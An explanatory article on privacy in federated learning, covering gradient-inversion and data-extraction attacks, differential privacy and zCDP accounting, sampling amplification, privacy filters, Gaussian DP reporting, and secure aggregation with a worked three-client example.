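# Zero-concentrated differential privacy with local gradient noise and secure aggregation in federated learning

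## Federated learning, privacy leaks and three places to add noise

Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices or institutions, called clients, which keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The usual example is a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The best training data is what people type, but that includes passwords and private messages, so there is good reason to leave it on the phone. However, the updates still carry information about the data.

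One defence has each client add a little random noise to its gradients or its update before anything leaves the device. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, then shows the server only the sum of the noisy updates, and zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) tracks the privacy lost over many rounds of training. The components date from 2016 and 2017, but combining them took longer. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, wrote that researchers understood the separate technologies very well but had done little work on combining them rigorously.

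### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. The model is a long vector of numbers w, its parameters. At the start of round t the server picks a random set of clients and broadcasts the current parameters w_t to them. Each client then trains on its own data. It takes a small batch b of examples and computes the gradient ∇ℓ(w; b), the vector of slopes of the prediction error with respect to each parameter. Then it moves the parameters a short step downhill:

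w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here η is the learning rate. After a set number of passes through its data, client k uploads its updated parameters to the server. The server averages the clients' parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples. The next round starts from this average, w_{t+1}.

If every client takes one step on all its data, this reduces to ordinary gradient descent spread over many machines (federated SGD). McMahan and colleagues preferred several local steps because uploading was the bottleneck. They assumed phones would upload at 1 MB per second at best and take part only when plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The extra local computation cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

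A client can equally well upload just the difference x_k between the parameters it ends with and the ones it received. Recent descriptions, such as *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), use this form of the update. Secure aggregation relies on the fact that the server needs only the sum of the x_k, not any individual one, to form the next model.

### What updates and finished models give away

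The 2016 paper already acknowledged the problem in a footnote. If the model has one parameter per word, the gradient is non-zero only for words the user has typed, so the server can read them off. A similar leak occurs in neural networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. For one example x, the gradient of a neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient of its bias is c, for some number c, so dividing the first by the second returns x exactly. In a batch, the examples' contributions add up, so the division works only at neurons that a single example activates. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) overcome this limit by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which isolates further examples that can be recovered the same way. From one gradient of a normally trained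 network, they recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The attack works only if the first layer connects every input to every neuron and the client sends a single gradient.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) described a more general attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The attacker guesses an input, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the client's. How well this works in practice is disputed. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that such attacks were unlikely to succeed against modern image classifiers and detectors even when the client trains on one image, though they did not consider attackers who hold a learned model of what the client's images look like. The two findings are compatible because they concern different attacks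 on different networks, but a system designer can infer little about one attack from the failure of another. Valadi and colleagues also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient data, and the providers did not extend the project.

The finished model can also leak data to people who never saw an update. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five simulated clients fine-tune language models on Chinese legal documents. One client then queried the resulting model with phrases that precede personal details in its own files. With about 45 million queries, it obtained up to 56.6% of the details that only a chosen other client held, mostly names, addresses and birthdays. That figure greatly overstates what federated training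 leaked, because the base model could already produce most of the details. In a comparison on the broadest set of prompts, it produced 4,611 of the 5,165 details that the trained model produced, leaving only 554 new ones, as well as 308 that the trained model did not. Still, after a single round, the attack obtained 23% and 26% from two models chosen because their pretraining had not included Chinese legal documents.

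*Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025) measured much lower rates with a different test. Depending on the task, between 0 and 4% of prompts led the model to reproduce or paraphrase some client's training text. Training the same model centrally gave similar rates, so keeping the data on the clients did not by itself reduce memorization.

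### Hiding a bounded contribution in noise

Differential privacy makes no reference to any particular attack. It limits how far one person's data can shift the probabilities of what an algorithm puts out. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's or one record's data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has a 10% chance without someone's data has at most a 27% chance with it. The survey *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) recommends a δ far below one divided by the number of records, since an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. It also gives ε ≤ 10 as the usual range in deep learning. At ε = 10, the inequality allows a probability to grow by a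 factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak if taken literally.

To meet the definition, one needs to know how much a single contribution can matter. The sensitivity of a quantity f is the largest possible distance ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ between its values on neighbouring datasets. For a sum of raw updates there is generally no known limit, so clients impose one by clipping, that is, by replacing an update x with

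x · min(1, C/‖x‖).

Clipping scales updates longer than the bound C down to length C and leaves the rest unchanged, so adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most C.

The server can add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the sum. In the worst case, an attacker knows every update except one. After subtracting the known updates, the attacker has either pure noise or noise plus a vector of length at most C. Along the direction of that vector, the two possibilities are Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and centres at most C apart. In all perpendicular directions they are identical. If the centres are the full C apart and y is the observed position along that direction, the log odds between the two hypotheses are (2yC − C²)/(2σ²). When σ is much larger than C, this is close to zero for nearly every y, so the attacker learns almost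 nothing. However, it grows without limit for extreme values of y, which is why Gaussian noise always needs a δ above zero.

For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula for the noise scale is σ = C·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier σ/C is about 9.7. The noise does not grow with the number of clients, so averaging over 10,000 clients reduces it to about a thousandth of C on each coordinate. Anything computed from the noisy sum, including the next model, has the same ε and δ guarantee, provided the computation does not use the data again. Further rounds do use the data again, so they add to the total privacy loss, which can be tracked with zCDP.

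McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added clipping and server-side noise to federated averaging. They estimated that, with 763,430 users, a next-word model would match the 17.5% accuracy of its non-private counterpart at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Private training needed about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, and roughly sixty times as much computation overall.

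### Whose data, and what kind of change

The protection a given ε provides depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Under record-level privacy they differ in one training example, whereas under user-level privacy they differ in everything one person contributed. The difference is large for a model trained on keyboard input, because each typed word is a training example, one user may supply thousands, and the same secret phrase may appear in many of them.

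A record-level guarantee implies only a weak user-level one. If nobody contributes more than k examples, (ε, δ) becomes (kε, k·e^{kε}·δ). *How to DP-fy ML* gives a case where 20 examples per user raise ε from 2 to 40 and δ from 10⁻²⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Clipping the client's whole update, as the 2017 algorithm does, is better because it limits the influence of all the client's data at once. When the clients are hospitals rather than phones, a record-level guarantee for each patient may be more sensible, because it is harder to hide any one hospital's contribution among so few.

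The other decision is whether the data that differ are removed or replaced. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset lacks them. This definition suits the question of whether a person took part at all, but it gives the two datasets different sizes, which complicates the analysis of training. Many authors therefore use zero-out adjacency, which replaces the missing contribution with a zero vector. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) adopts it because it keeps the size fixed and has nearly the same meaning. Zero-out adjacency does not change the algorithm; *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) calls it "an analysis device".

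Replacement adjacency lets the data change into any other data, and here the numbers move. Suppose each record is a number between −1 and 1 and the output is their sum. Removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, but swapping a −1 for a +1 changes it by 2. In the same way, two clipped updates that point in opposite directions lie 2C apart, so the sensitivity doubles. For Gaussian noise the zCDP parameter is

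ρ = (sensitivity)²/(2σ²),

which goes from C²/(2σ²) to 2C²/σ². The same algorithm with a noise multiplier of 1 thus has ρ = 0.5 under zero-out adjacency and ρ = 2 under replacement, and anyone who wants the original ρ back must double the noise.

The choice between the add/remove and replacement bounds matters in practice. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, considered an attacker who already knows that someone took part and wants to learn an attribute, such as the label on that person's record. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier 2,500 times, half the time with one record and half with a substitute, and measured how well an observer could tell the two groups apart. With their strongest test records, the leakage exceeded what the add/remove ε permits and stayed close to the replacement bound. Weaker tests, which altered only the input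 data of a network trained from scratch, did not exceed the add/remove bound. Most software libraries report the add/remove ε by default, so a user who wants to protect attributes may overestimate the protection.

### Who has to be trusted

So far the server has added the noise, an arrangement known as central differential privacy. Clients must trust the server with their raw updates, and the guarantee protects them only against people who see the noisy result. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and doesn't alter the model or training procedure, but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Central differential privacy doesn't protect clients against such a server, because it sees their updates before adding noise.

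Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the server. Each client adds enough noise to protect its update even if the server inspects it in isolation, which takes the full standard deviation σ that the server would have added once. Variances of independent noise add up, so the sum of n updates has noise variance nσ² and standard deviation √n·σ. With 10,000 clients, that is 100 times the central noise for the same protection of each client. After division by the number of clients, the error of the average is σ/√n, compared with σ/n in the central model, so a local scheme would need 10,000², or 100 million, clients to match the central error. The gap is often wider because the standard local definition compares any two possible inputs, which amounts to replacement and adds another factor of two relative to a central guarantee under zero-out adjacency. The added noise can greatly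 reduce a trained model's accuracy. Liu (2023), in *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator*, cites a local scheme that reached 10% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 image set, the same as guessing, where plain federated learning reached 62%.

Distributed differential privacy is meant to match the accuracy of the central model without a trusted server. Each of the n clients adds independent noise with a standard deviation of only σ/√n, so the summed noise has standard deviation σ.

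| Model | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | σ | every update, without noise |
| Local | σ | √n·σ | every update, with noise |
| Distributed | σ/√n | σ | only the noisy sum |

A single update with so little noise is almost unprotected. If anyone saw it alone, its ρ would be n times that of the sum. Clients must therefore trust that nobody can see it alone and that the other clients add their shares of the noise.

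Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Each client submits a vector of integers, masked with random numbers that cancel when the vectors are added. The addition is done modulo some number m, so totals wrap around to zero when they reach m, and the server learns only the resulting sum. Noise is still needed because an exact sum can also reveal private information. In the model with one parameter per word, the sum over 10,000 clients still has a non-zero entry for a surname that only one of them typed, so the server learns that someone typed it, though not who.

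## Adding up privacy loss over rounds: zero-concentrated differential privacy from 2016

Training runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and each round releases another noisy sum computed from the same data. An observer who sees all the sums can average away part of the noise. Privacy accounting is the calculation of how much the whole sequence reveals about the data.

The simplest rule adds the ε values, so k rounds with ε each give a total privacy loss of kε. Steinke (2022) proves in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that no better rule exists when δ = 0. However, the worst case is rare in his example. If each round adds Laplace noise, the loss reaches kε only when all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. Accepting a δ of that size allows us to ignore such outputs, but we then need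 to know the distribution of the loss as well as its maximum.

### The privacy loss as a random variable

Let P be the distribution of an algorithm's output on the true dataset D, and Q its distribution on a neighbouring dataset D′. Someone who observes the output y can measure how strongly it favours D over D′ by the log ratio

Z = ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

Z, known as the privacy loss, is random because y is random. A positive value is evidence for the true dataset, a negative value is evidence for the wrong one, and zero favours neither. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for telling the two datasets apart compares Z with a threshold. The distribution of Z therefore determines how well an attacker can do.

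With δ = 0, ε-differential privacy means that Z never exceeds ε. For (ε, δ)-DP it is enough that Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The exact condition is a little weaker:

E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over outputs drawn from P. An output whose loss is only just above ε hardly counts towards δ.

For Gaussian noise, Z is the log odds already derived for the worst-case attacker. Suppose the sums computed from D and D′ lie a distance d apart, where d is at most the sensitivity Δ. Measured from the sum for D′, the observed position along the line between them is y = d + σg, where g is a standard normal number. Putting this into the log odds gives

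Z = (2yd − d²)/(2σ²) = d²/(2σ²) + (d/σ)·g.

So Z has a Gaussian distribution with mean d²/(2σ²) and variance d²/σ², twice the mean, however many parameters the model has.

### Two definitions of concentrated privacy

Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, based a new definition of privacy on this variable. They pointed out that people who account in ε and δ usually keep the loss of every computation very small, although a moderate loss in one may be harmless if the total stays under control. Their definition bounds the mean of Z and requires its deviations from the mean to have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. Over k rounds, the bound on the mean grows by a factor of k, but τ grows by a factor of only √k. The definition also rules out algorithms with a small chance of unlimited loss, which (ε, δ)-DP permits.

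Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds*, replaced the two parameters with one. They used the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[e^((α−1)Z)].

This is a kind of average of Z in which large losses weigh more as α grows. As α approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary mean, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the largest possible loss. An algorithm M satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every α above 1,

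D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα.

The Gaussian case explains why the bound is a straight line in α. If Z is Gaussian with mean m and variance 2m, then

E[e^((α−1)Z)] = e^((α−1)m + (α−1)²m) = e^((α−1)αm),

so D_α = αm at every order. In the previous calculation m was d²/(2σ²), which is largest when d = Δ. Gaussian noise therefore satisfies zCDP with the value quoted earlier,

ρ = Δ²/(2σ²),

and with no smaller ρ. For any other algorithm, ρ-zCDP means that the exponential averages of its loss are no larger than those of Gaussian noise with the same ρ. The discrete Gaussian, an integer-valued relative that Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020) analyse in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, meets the same bound. So does every algorithm that satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0, with ρ = ε²/2.

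The "zero" in the name refers to limiting how far the privacy loss rises above zero, whereas Dwork and Rothblum limit how far it deviates from its mean. The difference matters because the server processes every noisy sum into a new model. Processing an output never increases a Rényi divergence, so it preserves ρ-zCDP. However, it can lower the mean loss by more than it lowers the tail, which increases deviations from the mean. Dwork and Rothblum's parameters can therefore get worse even without further access to the data.

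zCDP also handles groups of records neatly. If one change of the data costs ρ₁ and a further change costs ρ₂, making both costs at most (√ρ₁ + √ρ₂)². A person with s records has protection s²ρ, and there is no δ to inflate.

### Why ρ adds up

In federated learning, later rounds depend on earlier ones, because the model that clients receive in round 2 comes from the noisy sum of round 1. The following proof allows for this dependence.

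Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outputs of two rounds. The probability of seeing both is the probability of Y₁ times the probability of Y₂ given Y₁, so the logarithm splits and the total loss is Z₁ + Z₂. Suppose round 1 satisfies ρ₁-zCDP, and round 2 satisfies ρ₂-zCDP whatever value Y₁ took. Averaging over Y₂ first, with Y₁ held fixed, gives

E[e^((α−1)(Z₁+Z₂))] = E[ e^((α−1)Z₁) · E[e^((α−1)Z₂) | Y₁] ]

≤ e^((α−1)αρ₂) · E[e^((α−1)Z₁)]

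≤ e^((α−1)α(ρ₁+ρ₂)).

Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives D_α ≤ (ρ₁ + ρ₂)α, which is the definition of (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of rounds.

The proof depends on the condition "whatever value Y₁ took", and clipping justifies it. No client's clipped update is longer than C, whichever model the server broadcasts, so the same noise always gives the same ρ. The proof also assumes that ρ₂ was fixed before training began.

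### Converting ρ into ε and δ

Since most people still state guarantees as ε and δ, ρ has to be converted at the end. The 2016 conversion bounds the probability that Z exceeds ε. Whenever Z > ε, the quantity e^((α−1)(Z−ε)) is above 1, so its average is at least that probability:

Pr[Z > ε] ≤ E[e^((α−1)(Z−ε))] ≤ e^((α−1)(αρ−ε)).

The right-hand side is smallest at α = (ε + ρ)/(2ρ), where it equals e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

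ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With a clipping bound of 1 and total noise of standard deviation 5, one round has ρ = 1/(2·25) = 0.02, and a client that takes part ten times accumulates ρ = 0.2. With δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so ε = 0.2 + 2√(0.2 · 13.8), or about 3.5. Converting each round to ε separately and adding the results gives a much larger value. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁶, each round may use only 10⁻⁷, which gives ε = 1.16 per round and 11.6 for ten. The gap widens with more rounds, because ρ grows linearly and its square root dominates the conversion. Forty participations give ε = 7.4, about twice the value for ten.

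The advanced composition theorem, an older rule, also gives a bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Dwork and Rothblum's sharpened version gives a total ε of about 33 for the ten rounds, three times the plain sum. At this δ, the theorem can give a smaller total than simple addition only after about 30 rounds, however small the loss in each. It also requires bounding the tail of the privacy loss twice, once to find each round's ε and once for the total, whereas zCDP requires this only at the end.

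Canonne and colleagues tightened the conversion in 2020. The 2016 argument treats every output with Z > ε as a complete failure, although the exact condition counts it only by 1 − e^(ε−Z). Bounding that smaller quantity directly gives

δ = min over α > 1 of e^((α−1)(αρ−ε))/(α − 1) · (1 − 1/α)^α.

A computer finds the best α by bisection. In the example, ε falls from 3.52 to 3.13. Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues found the best possible conversion in the same year, but Canonne and colleagues report that it gives very similar results and becomes numerically unstable when δ is small. Kairouz and colleagues cite the 2020 conversion in their work on federated learning.

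Some of the remaining slack comes from zCDP itself, which keeps only an upper bound on the loss. If all the noise is Gaussian, the ten losses add up to another Gaussian with mean 0.2 and variance 0.4, and the exact condition becomes

δ = Φ̄((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Φ̄((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds x.

| Accounting for ten participations | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
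|---|---|
| Convert each round, then add | 11.6 |
| Add ρ, then use the 2016 conversion | 3.52 |
| Add ρ, then use the 2020 conversion | 3.13 |
| Exact value for Gaussian noise | 2.92 |

A designer usually starts with a target ε and solves for the noise. Rearranging the 2016 conversion gives ρ = (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ))². For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ρ is 0.0175, so ten participations need a noise multiplier of about 17.

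### Why random sampling does not lower ρ

The example charges a client only for rounds it takes part in. If chance decides who takes part, there may be a further saving, because an observer cannot be sure that the client's data entered a given sum at all. This effect is known as amplification by sampling. Suppose each client joins a round independently with probability p, a scheme called Poisson sampling, and the round is (ε, δ)-DP for those who join. In Steinke's statement of the result, the sampled round satisfies (ε′, pδ)-DP with

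ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)).

With p = 1%, the single-round guarantee of ε = 1.16 and δ = 10⁻⁷ improves to ε = 0.022 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

The same sampling does nothing for ρ. Let Q be the distribution of the noisy sum without the client, and P₀ the distribution when the client definitely takes part. With sampling, the sum follows (1 − p)Q + pP₀. If L stands for the ratio P₀(y)/Q(y), the new ratio is 1 − p + pL, which is at least pL. Sampling therefore lowers the loss of any output by at most ln(1/p), or 4.6 when p is 1%. Under Gaussian noise the loss has no upper limit, so outputs far out in the tail remain almost as revealing as before. For a client whose update has the full length C, putting pL into the formula for the Rényi divergence gives

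D_α ≥ ρα − (α/(α − 1)) · ln(1/p).

The last term divided by α goes to zero as α grows. A bound of the form ρ′α can therefore hold at every order only if ρ′ is at least the original ρ.

The effect varies greatly between orders. In the example with σ = 5 and p = 1%, the divergence at order 2 falls by a factor of 10,000, from 0.04 to about 0.000004. At order 1,000 it falls from 20 to no lower than 15.4. The divergence at such high orders depends on outputs too rare to matter at δ = 10⁻⁶, but the definition of zCDP still includes these orders.

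Bun, Dwork and colleagues proposed a refinement, truncated concentrated differential privacy, in *Composable and Versatile Privacy via Truncated CDP*. It requires the bound ρα only for orders below a cutoff ω. Over several rounds, the values of ρ add up and the smallest cutoff applies. Below a suitable cutoff, sampling reduces ρ roughly in proportion to p², as it does at order 2 in the example.

Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov introduced in 2017 with sampling in deep learning in mind, drops the straight line altogether. It records a separate bound at each order and adds up the bounds order by order. At the end, one converts at whichever order gives the smallest ε. For Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling and a whole-number α, expanding (1 − p + pL)^α gives the divergence of one round:

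D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σⱼ (α choose j) (1 − p)^(α−j) pʲ e^(j(j−1)ρ),

where j runs from 0 to α. The divergence in the opposite direction, from Q to the sampled distribution, is never larger. Over 1,000 rounds with p = 1%, a client takes part ten times on average. At order 70 each round has a divergence of 0.000147, the total is 0.147, and the 2020 conversion gives ε = 0.27.

Numerical accountants work directly with the distribution of Z instead of using divergences. A program stores the distribution for one round on a fine grid, rounding losses up so that any error overstates the privacy loss. The loss over several rounds is a sum, so the program combines the distributions by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent numbers. It then applies the exact condition for δ. For the ten unsampled rounds, this reproduces the 2.92 in the table, up to the error from the grid.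 Sampled rounds have no such simple formula. For them, the method avoids the slack of the RDP conversion but needs more computation.

### Sampling or counting participations

A system can also limit how often each client takes part and add ρ only for the rounds that client joins. A round without the client adds nothing to the client's privacy loss because, given everything released earlier, the sum has the same distribution whether or not the client's data exist. Clients need not be selected at random, and each phone can count its own rounds. The approach also works with noise correlated across rounds, but one then has to compute the sensitivity for all of a client's participations together.

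For 1,000 rounds with σ = 5 and C = 1, the choice of accounting makes a very large difference:

| Accounting | Assumption about participation | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP over every round | none | 52 |
| zCDP with a participation limit | at most ten rounds per client | 3.1 |
| RDP with sampling | each client joins with probability 1%, unseen by the observer | 0.27 |

The last figure, which looks by far the best, requires the list of participants to be secret, and in federated learning it often isn't. The server chooses the clients and exchanges messages with them, so it normally knows who took part, even with secure aggregation. The privacy loss to an honest-but-curious server is then that of the unsampled round. The amplified ε applies only to outsiders who see the models but not the list of participants.

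Phones' availability also depends on the time of day and their owners' habits, so nobody can guarantee that each phone participates with probability exactly p. Even when the server can draw clients at random, the sampling method has to match the definition of neighbouring datasets. Steinke's theorem covers Poisson sampling under add/remove adjacency. If the server draws a fixed number of clients, as in federated averaging, leaving one out means bringing another in, so the theorem needs replacement adjacency.

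Sampling records within a client is easier to justify when the aim is record-level privacy. The client can hide from the server which records are in each random batch, preserving the uncertainty that amplification depends on. But this doesn't improve user-level privacy, because random batches don't hide whether the user took part.

### Budgets chosen during training

So far, every ρ has been fixed in advance. But an engineer may want to lower the noise when learning stalls, or stop as soon as the model is good enough. Both decisions depend on earlier noisy outputs, so the total privacy loss becomes random. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) distinguishes two ways to handle this. A privacy filter takes a fixed budget and halts the computation before the budget runs out. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and gives a valid running total at any time. The paper proves that filters can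 match ordinary composition up to constant factors, while every odometer is sometimes worse by a small factor that grows with the problem size.

For Rényi divergences the filter turns out to be very simple. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) shows that one can add up the parameters as if they had been fixed beforehand and stop before the sum exceeds the budget. The earlier proof needs only a small change to show why this works for zCDP. Start from the last round. Given everything released before it, its ρ is a known number no larger than the remaining budget b, so

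E[e^((α−1)Z)] ≤ e^((α−1)αb)

for that round. One round earlier, the known cost ρ and the remainder b − ρ again add up to no more than the budget available at that point. Working back to the start, the whole run satisfies zCDP with the original budget. In the running example, a server with a budget of 0.2 could spend 0.02 on each of five rounds, see that progress has stalled, and spend the remaining 0.1 on a single round with noise of about 2.2.

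*Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the filter to approximate zCDP, in which the bound may fail with a small probability δ. Converting its result gives an (ε, δ) filter that matches the rate of advanced composition with parameters fixed in advance. Engineers who set the total privacy budget before training can therefore adapt the noise during training with essentially no extra privacy loss. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) applies the same framework to methods that start from an accuracy target and set the privacy loss as they run.

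The 2020 paper also runs a separate filter for each data point. In federated learning, a client whose clipped update has length 0.5 instead of 1 has a privacy loss of only ρ = 0.005 per round, so a budget of 0.2 would last for 40 participations instead of ten. If the server can see who takes part, it can see when the client stops, which depends on the lengths of the client's updates and therefore on its private data. To hide this, the client would have to keep taking part after its budget ran out, sending zero vectors.

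### Reporting one Gaussian parameter

A single pair of ε and δ is a poor description of Gaussian noise, because the noise satisfies a different ε for every δ and the pair gives only one point on that curve. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the whole curve with one number. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if telling its outputs on neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a standard normal number from one whose mean is shifted by μ. In terms of errors, an attacker with a false-alarm rate a must miss at least a fraction

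Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

of the true cases, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Gaussian noise with sensitivity Δ has μ = Δ/σ exactly, so ρ = μ²/2. The ten participations in the example give μ = √0.4, or about 0.63.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an attacker facing μ = 0.63 detects at most 16% of true cases. The pair ε = 2.92 and δ = 10⁻⁶ is also exact for this training run, but the upper bound on detection from that pair alone is 93%. A reader who sees only the pair could therefore think the protection is much weaker than it is.

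For this reason, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) proposes that developers report μ instead. In its experiments, μ conveyed nearly the same information as the full curve of ε against δ in many practical cases. According to the paper, μ is especially useful for regulators, who can derive whichever measure of risk they want from it.

It is less obvious which μ a regulator should choose. In the 2019 paper, μ up to 0.5 counts as reasonable privacy and μ of 6 or more as almost no privacy guarantee, which leaves a wide range in between. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) recommends dividing a familiar ε by 5 as a conservative general conversion. For ε = 2.92 this gives μ = 0.58, slightly stricter than the actual 0.63. The customary upper limit of ε = 10 becomes μ = 2, at which an attacker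 with a 5% false alarm rate could detect 64% of true cases.

Not every guarantee fits this form. A bound on ρ alone doesn't establish μ = √(2ρ) unless the noise is Gaussian, because other privacy loss distributions can satisfy the same zCDP bound with a different error curve. Sampled rounds come close to a Gaussian curve only after many repetitions. If there is any chance of total failure, such as an attacker breaking the encryption and reading an update, no finite μ holds for the whole system, so developers would have to report the probability of failure separately.

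## How secure aggregation hides individual updates: protocols from 2017 to 2026

Distributed differential privacy works only if nobody can see an individual update, because each one is only lightly noised. Adding up phones' updates in secret is hard because an update may contain millions of numbers and phones often go offline halfway through. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed a protocol to handle both problems. They wanted each phone to send at most about twice as much data as it would without protection, and the server to get the sum no matter which phones dropped out. Phones can't easily connect to one another, so every message passes through the server.

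### Masks that cancel

The masks cancel because clients use them in pairs. Two clients share a secret vector of random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If x_i is the update of client i and p_ij is the mask it shares with client j, client i sends

y_i = x_i + Σ_{j>i} p_ij − Σ_{j<i} p_ji (mod m).

Working modulo m hides x_i perfectly, because adding a uniformly random number makes every result from 0 to m − 1 equally likely, whatever x_i was. It also means that clients must first round their updates to integers and that m must exceed the largest possible sum.

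Each pair of clients agrees on a short random seed and expands it into a mask, because sending whole masks to every partner would take far too much communication. They expand the seed with a pseudorandom generator, a function whose long output no feasible computation can distinguish from random numbers. The seed comes from Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Client i keeps a secret number a_i and publishes g^(a_i), where g is a public element of a suitable group. Clients i and j each raise the other's published value to their own secret number, so both get g^(a_i·a_j). The server relays the published values but can't feasibly compute the shared one.

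### Secret shares and a second mask

If a client drops out after the others have applied the masks they share with it, those masks don't cancel and the sum is useless. The remaining clients could send the server the missing seeds, but one of them may drop out before replying, which would require another recovery round, and so on. To avoid this, each client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. Any t shares can reconstruct the key, but fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

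Shamir's secret sharing achieves this with polynomials. For t = 2, the secret is the height of a random straight line at x = 0, and the shares are its heights at other points. With the secret 7 and the line 7 + 5x modulo 11, the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 6 and 0. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single share is consistent with every possible secret, because each secret has a line that passes through that point. For larger t, clients use polynomials of degree t − 1.

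Recovery creates a new danger because the server may decide that a slow client has dropped out, collect the shares of its key, and then receive its masked update after all. The server could then remove every mask from that update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each client add a second mask, expanded from a seed that the client also splits into shares. For each client, the survivors reveal their shares of this second seed if the update arrived or their shares of the key if it didn't, but never both.

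With an honest-but-curious server, the whole protocol takes four exchanges:

1. Each client sends the server two public keys, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting shares. The server passes them on.
2. Each client splits its secret masking key and its second seed into shares, encrypts them for the other clients and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived. The survivors send the appropriate shares, and the server reconstructs and removes the remaining masks.

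A further exchange, in which clients sign the list of survivors, guards against a server that tells different clients different things.

### An example with three clients

In this example, the updates are single numbers, the modulus is 20 and the threshold t is 2. Clients 1 and 2 share the pairwise mask 14, clients 1 and 3 share 9, and clients 2 and 3 share 6.

| Client | Update | Second mask | Pairwise masks | Value sent (mod 20) |
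|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | +14, +9 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | −14, +6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | −9, −6 | 14 |

If everyone finishes, the pairwise masks cancel when the server adds the values sent, which total 35, or 15 modulo 20. The server then reconstructs the second masks, which add up to 23, or 3 modulo 20, and subtracts them to get 12, the correct sum.

Now suppose client 3 vanishes before sending its value. The server has 13 + 8 = 21, or 1. Clients 1 and 2 send their shares of their own second seeds and of client 3's key. With that key and the other two clients' public keys, the server regenerates the masks 9 and 6. It subtracts 7 + 11 + 9 + 6 = 33 from 1 and gets −32, which is 8 modulo 20, the sum of the two remaining updates. (The dropout also takes away client 3's share of the noise, if the clients add any.)

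If client 3's value of 14 arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks by adding 15, which gives 9 modulo 20. This is the sum of the update, 4, and the second mask, 5. The surviving clients won't reveal their shares of the second mask, so the update stays hidden. Without that mask, the server would learn the update.

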